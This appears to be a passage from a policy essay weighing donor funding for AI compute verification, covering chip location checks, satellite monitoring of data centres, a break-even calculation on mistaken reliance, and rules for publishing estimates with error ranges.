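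Workload verification is the hardest of the six to do, and a treaty on how chips are used would need it most. Longview asked for designs that could work within one to five years, preferably on existing Nvidia chips. It wanted sensors that infer a chip's work from its power use or heat, and prototypes of location checks, in which a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds means that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. However, an owner who extracts the chip's secret key could have another computer answer in its place.

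Longview wants such devices to deter "covert adversaries", its term for those who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. A seal that reveals tampering may be enough to deter them. Longview does not expect the devices to stop a state that is willing to cheat openly. The call is weak on hidden backdoors. Longview recognises that these could be a serious barrier to trust, but it offered to fund only surveys and position papers on them. That may be acceptable for American export rules, but for a treaty, China would want to know whether a US-designed device was also spying on it.

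### A break-even calculation

The figures here are an illustration and not an estimate of any real grant. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that monitoring closes a real gap in what governments can detect, and that closing the gap raises the odds of a sound agreement by 5 percentage points. The expected gain is 1.5 points (0.30 × 5). Suppose also that mistaken reliance on the monitoring, with governments dropping inspections they still need, would lower the odds by 3 points. The grant does more harm than good only if the chance of such reliance is above 50 per cent, since 0.50 × 3 is also 1.5. In general:

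break-even chance of mistaken reliance = (chance of closing a gap × gain) ÷ loss

The break-even chance would halve if we halved the chance of closing a gap, halved the gain or doubled the loss. So the assumption we know least about matters most. The next table varies one assumption at a time across ranges that seem plausible.

| Assumption | Pessimistic value | Break-even chance | Optimistic value | Break-even chance |
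|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of closing a gap (30%) | 10% | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| Gain if it does (5 points) | 2 points | 20% | 8 points | 80% |
| Loss from mistaken reliance (3 points) | 10 points | 15% | 1 point | No chance is high enough |

Whether the grant helps depends most on the size of the loss from mistaken reliance. If the loss is one point, the grant helps on balance even if reliance is certain, but if it is ten points, a 15 per cent chance of reliance is enough to cancel the gain. Historical cases, including the Open Skies withdrawal, provide little evidence about the size of this loss. A funder who thinks an unsound AI agreement could be disastrous should assume a large loss, and should then care more about how analysts present their findings than about how many sites they cover.

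Passing this test is not enough to justify a grant, because the money might be better spent elsewhere. If the chance of mistaken reliance is 20 per cent, the net gain from monitoring is 0.9 percentage points (1.5 − 0.6). Suppose the same money spent on workload verification had only a 5 per cent chance of success, but success would raise the chance of an agreement by 20 points. The expected gain would be 1 point, slightly more than from monitoring.

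### The case against paying for monitoring

Commercial firms may collect the data without donors' support, but they have little reason to publish it, because their customers pay for information that others lack. SemiAnalysis, a research company, already sells businesses a model of data centres that uses satellite images. Its data may be as good as Epoch AI's or better, but a foreign ministry could not repeat the analysis. Epoch AI, by contrast, releases its data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. Donors should therefore leave market forecasts to commercial firms and fund what those firms have no reason to release, such as methods, error rates and data on sites that interest no investor.

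If a firm would have published the same data anyway, the grant achieves nothing. A 50 per cent chance of this halves both the expected gain and the expected harm, so the grant is worth half as much, but the break-even chance stays the same.

A more troubling objection is that published maps could help someone attack a data centre. Many American sites have already appeared in planning applications and the press, so another map of their locations adds little. But Epoch's public satellite viewer also outlines the turbines, backup generators and cooling equipment, which a saboteur would want to find. Major governments can find this equipment with their own satellites, but the labels might save smaller groups some work, especially in countries where less is already public. Epoch could keep publishing the count and the power estimate but show the labelled images only to researchers who need to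 check them.

Publishing national totals could also encourage racing. American politicians who see how far China is behind might feel able to slow down, or might try to extend the lead. Chinese officials could take the same figures as a reason to build faster. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* raises this worry about nuclear transparency, but nobody has measured the effect for AI. Poor information can also cause racing. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that reconnaissance satellites later disproved. Better data may be safer than exaggerated guesses, but this reply is weaker than the one about commercial firms.

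Finally, funding for monitoring may take money from harder verification work. Maps of data centres produce results within months and attract press coverage, while a tamper-proof chip enclosure may take years and fail. The published sums do not show that this has happened, since Longview's call alone was worth between about three-quarters of the tracker grant and almost four times as much. Stopping a monitoring grant also would not automatically speed up the harder work, because a satellite analyst cannot easily switch to testing chips. The risk is greatest with a donor who has one fixed budget for "verification". Such a donor could set aside money for workload research before considering applications for monitoring.

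### A publication policy for monitors

Donors can reduce the chance that readers wrongly rely on an estimate by requiring grantees to publish every estimate with its error range and the date of the latest image. Readers could then see whether a figure was precise enough to check compliance with a limit.

The same entry should state what the analysts cannot see, which for most data centres includes who is using the chips and for what. National totals need a similar warning about missing sites, with a separate estimate of coverage for each country. Applying Epoch's worldwide figure of 45 per cent to China would seriously underestimate what is missing there.

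Even-handed coverage means using the same rules for every country. Epoch's lower size threshold for sites abroad sensibly fills gaps, but it could look like closer scrutiny of foreigners. Epoch could publish one list with a common size threshold for comparisons and a separate list of smaller sites. Site owners and governments in any country should be able to submit corrections, as governments can with Landmine Monitor, and the analysts should publish the corrections they accept.

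Analysts should also claim only what their evidence supports. The Federation's study has one picture of 12 turbines at xAI's Memphis site and concludes from it that "satellite imagery proves that xAI's behaviors have altered", but the picture shows only what was visible there on one day. Human rights investigators have begun to use different standards of evidence for journalism and for courts. AI monitors could similarly say whether a finding is strong enough for a news story, for a request to inspect, or for an accusation that a government has broken an agreement.

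Monitors need rules on withholding images before a crisis. A monitor could decide to delay images of any data centre in a war zone by a fixed number of days, whichever country owns it. If it waited until a war began, its own government might press it to protect one side, as the United States pressed the imaging companies in 2026.

Readers in rival countries will also look at who pays the analysts. Epoch discloses its donors and clients, and says it wants full editorial independence over the work it publishes. It also sells custom research. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and the government bodies it lists are British or European. Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. But an organisation that measures how fast companies are building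 should not profit if their shares rise, and a donor could reasonably ask it to sell those stocks.

As a last condition, a donor should ask Epoch to promise in writing that, if an official cites its data as a reason to drop inspections, it will reply that its images cannot show what the chips are doing. Epoch does not recommend policies, but it says it may point out their consequences, so it is free to make that reply. The promise matters because the official's claim will reach many more people than the error range in the database.
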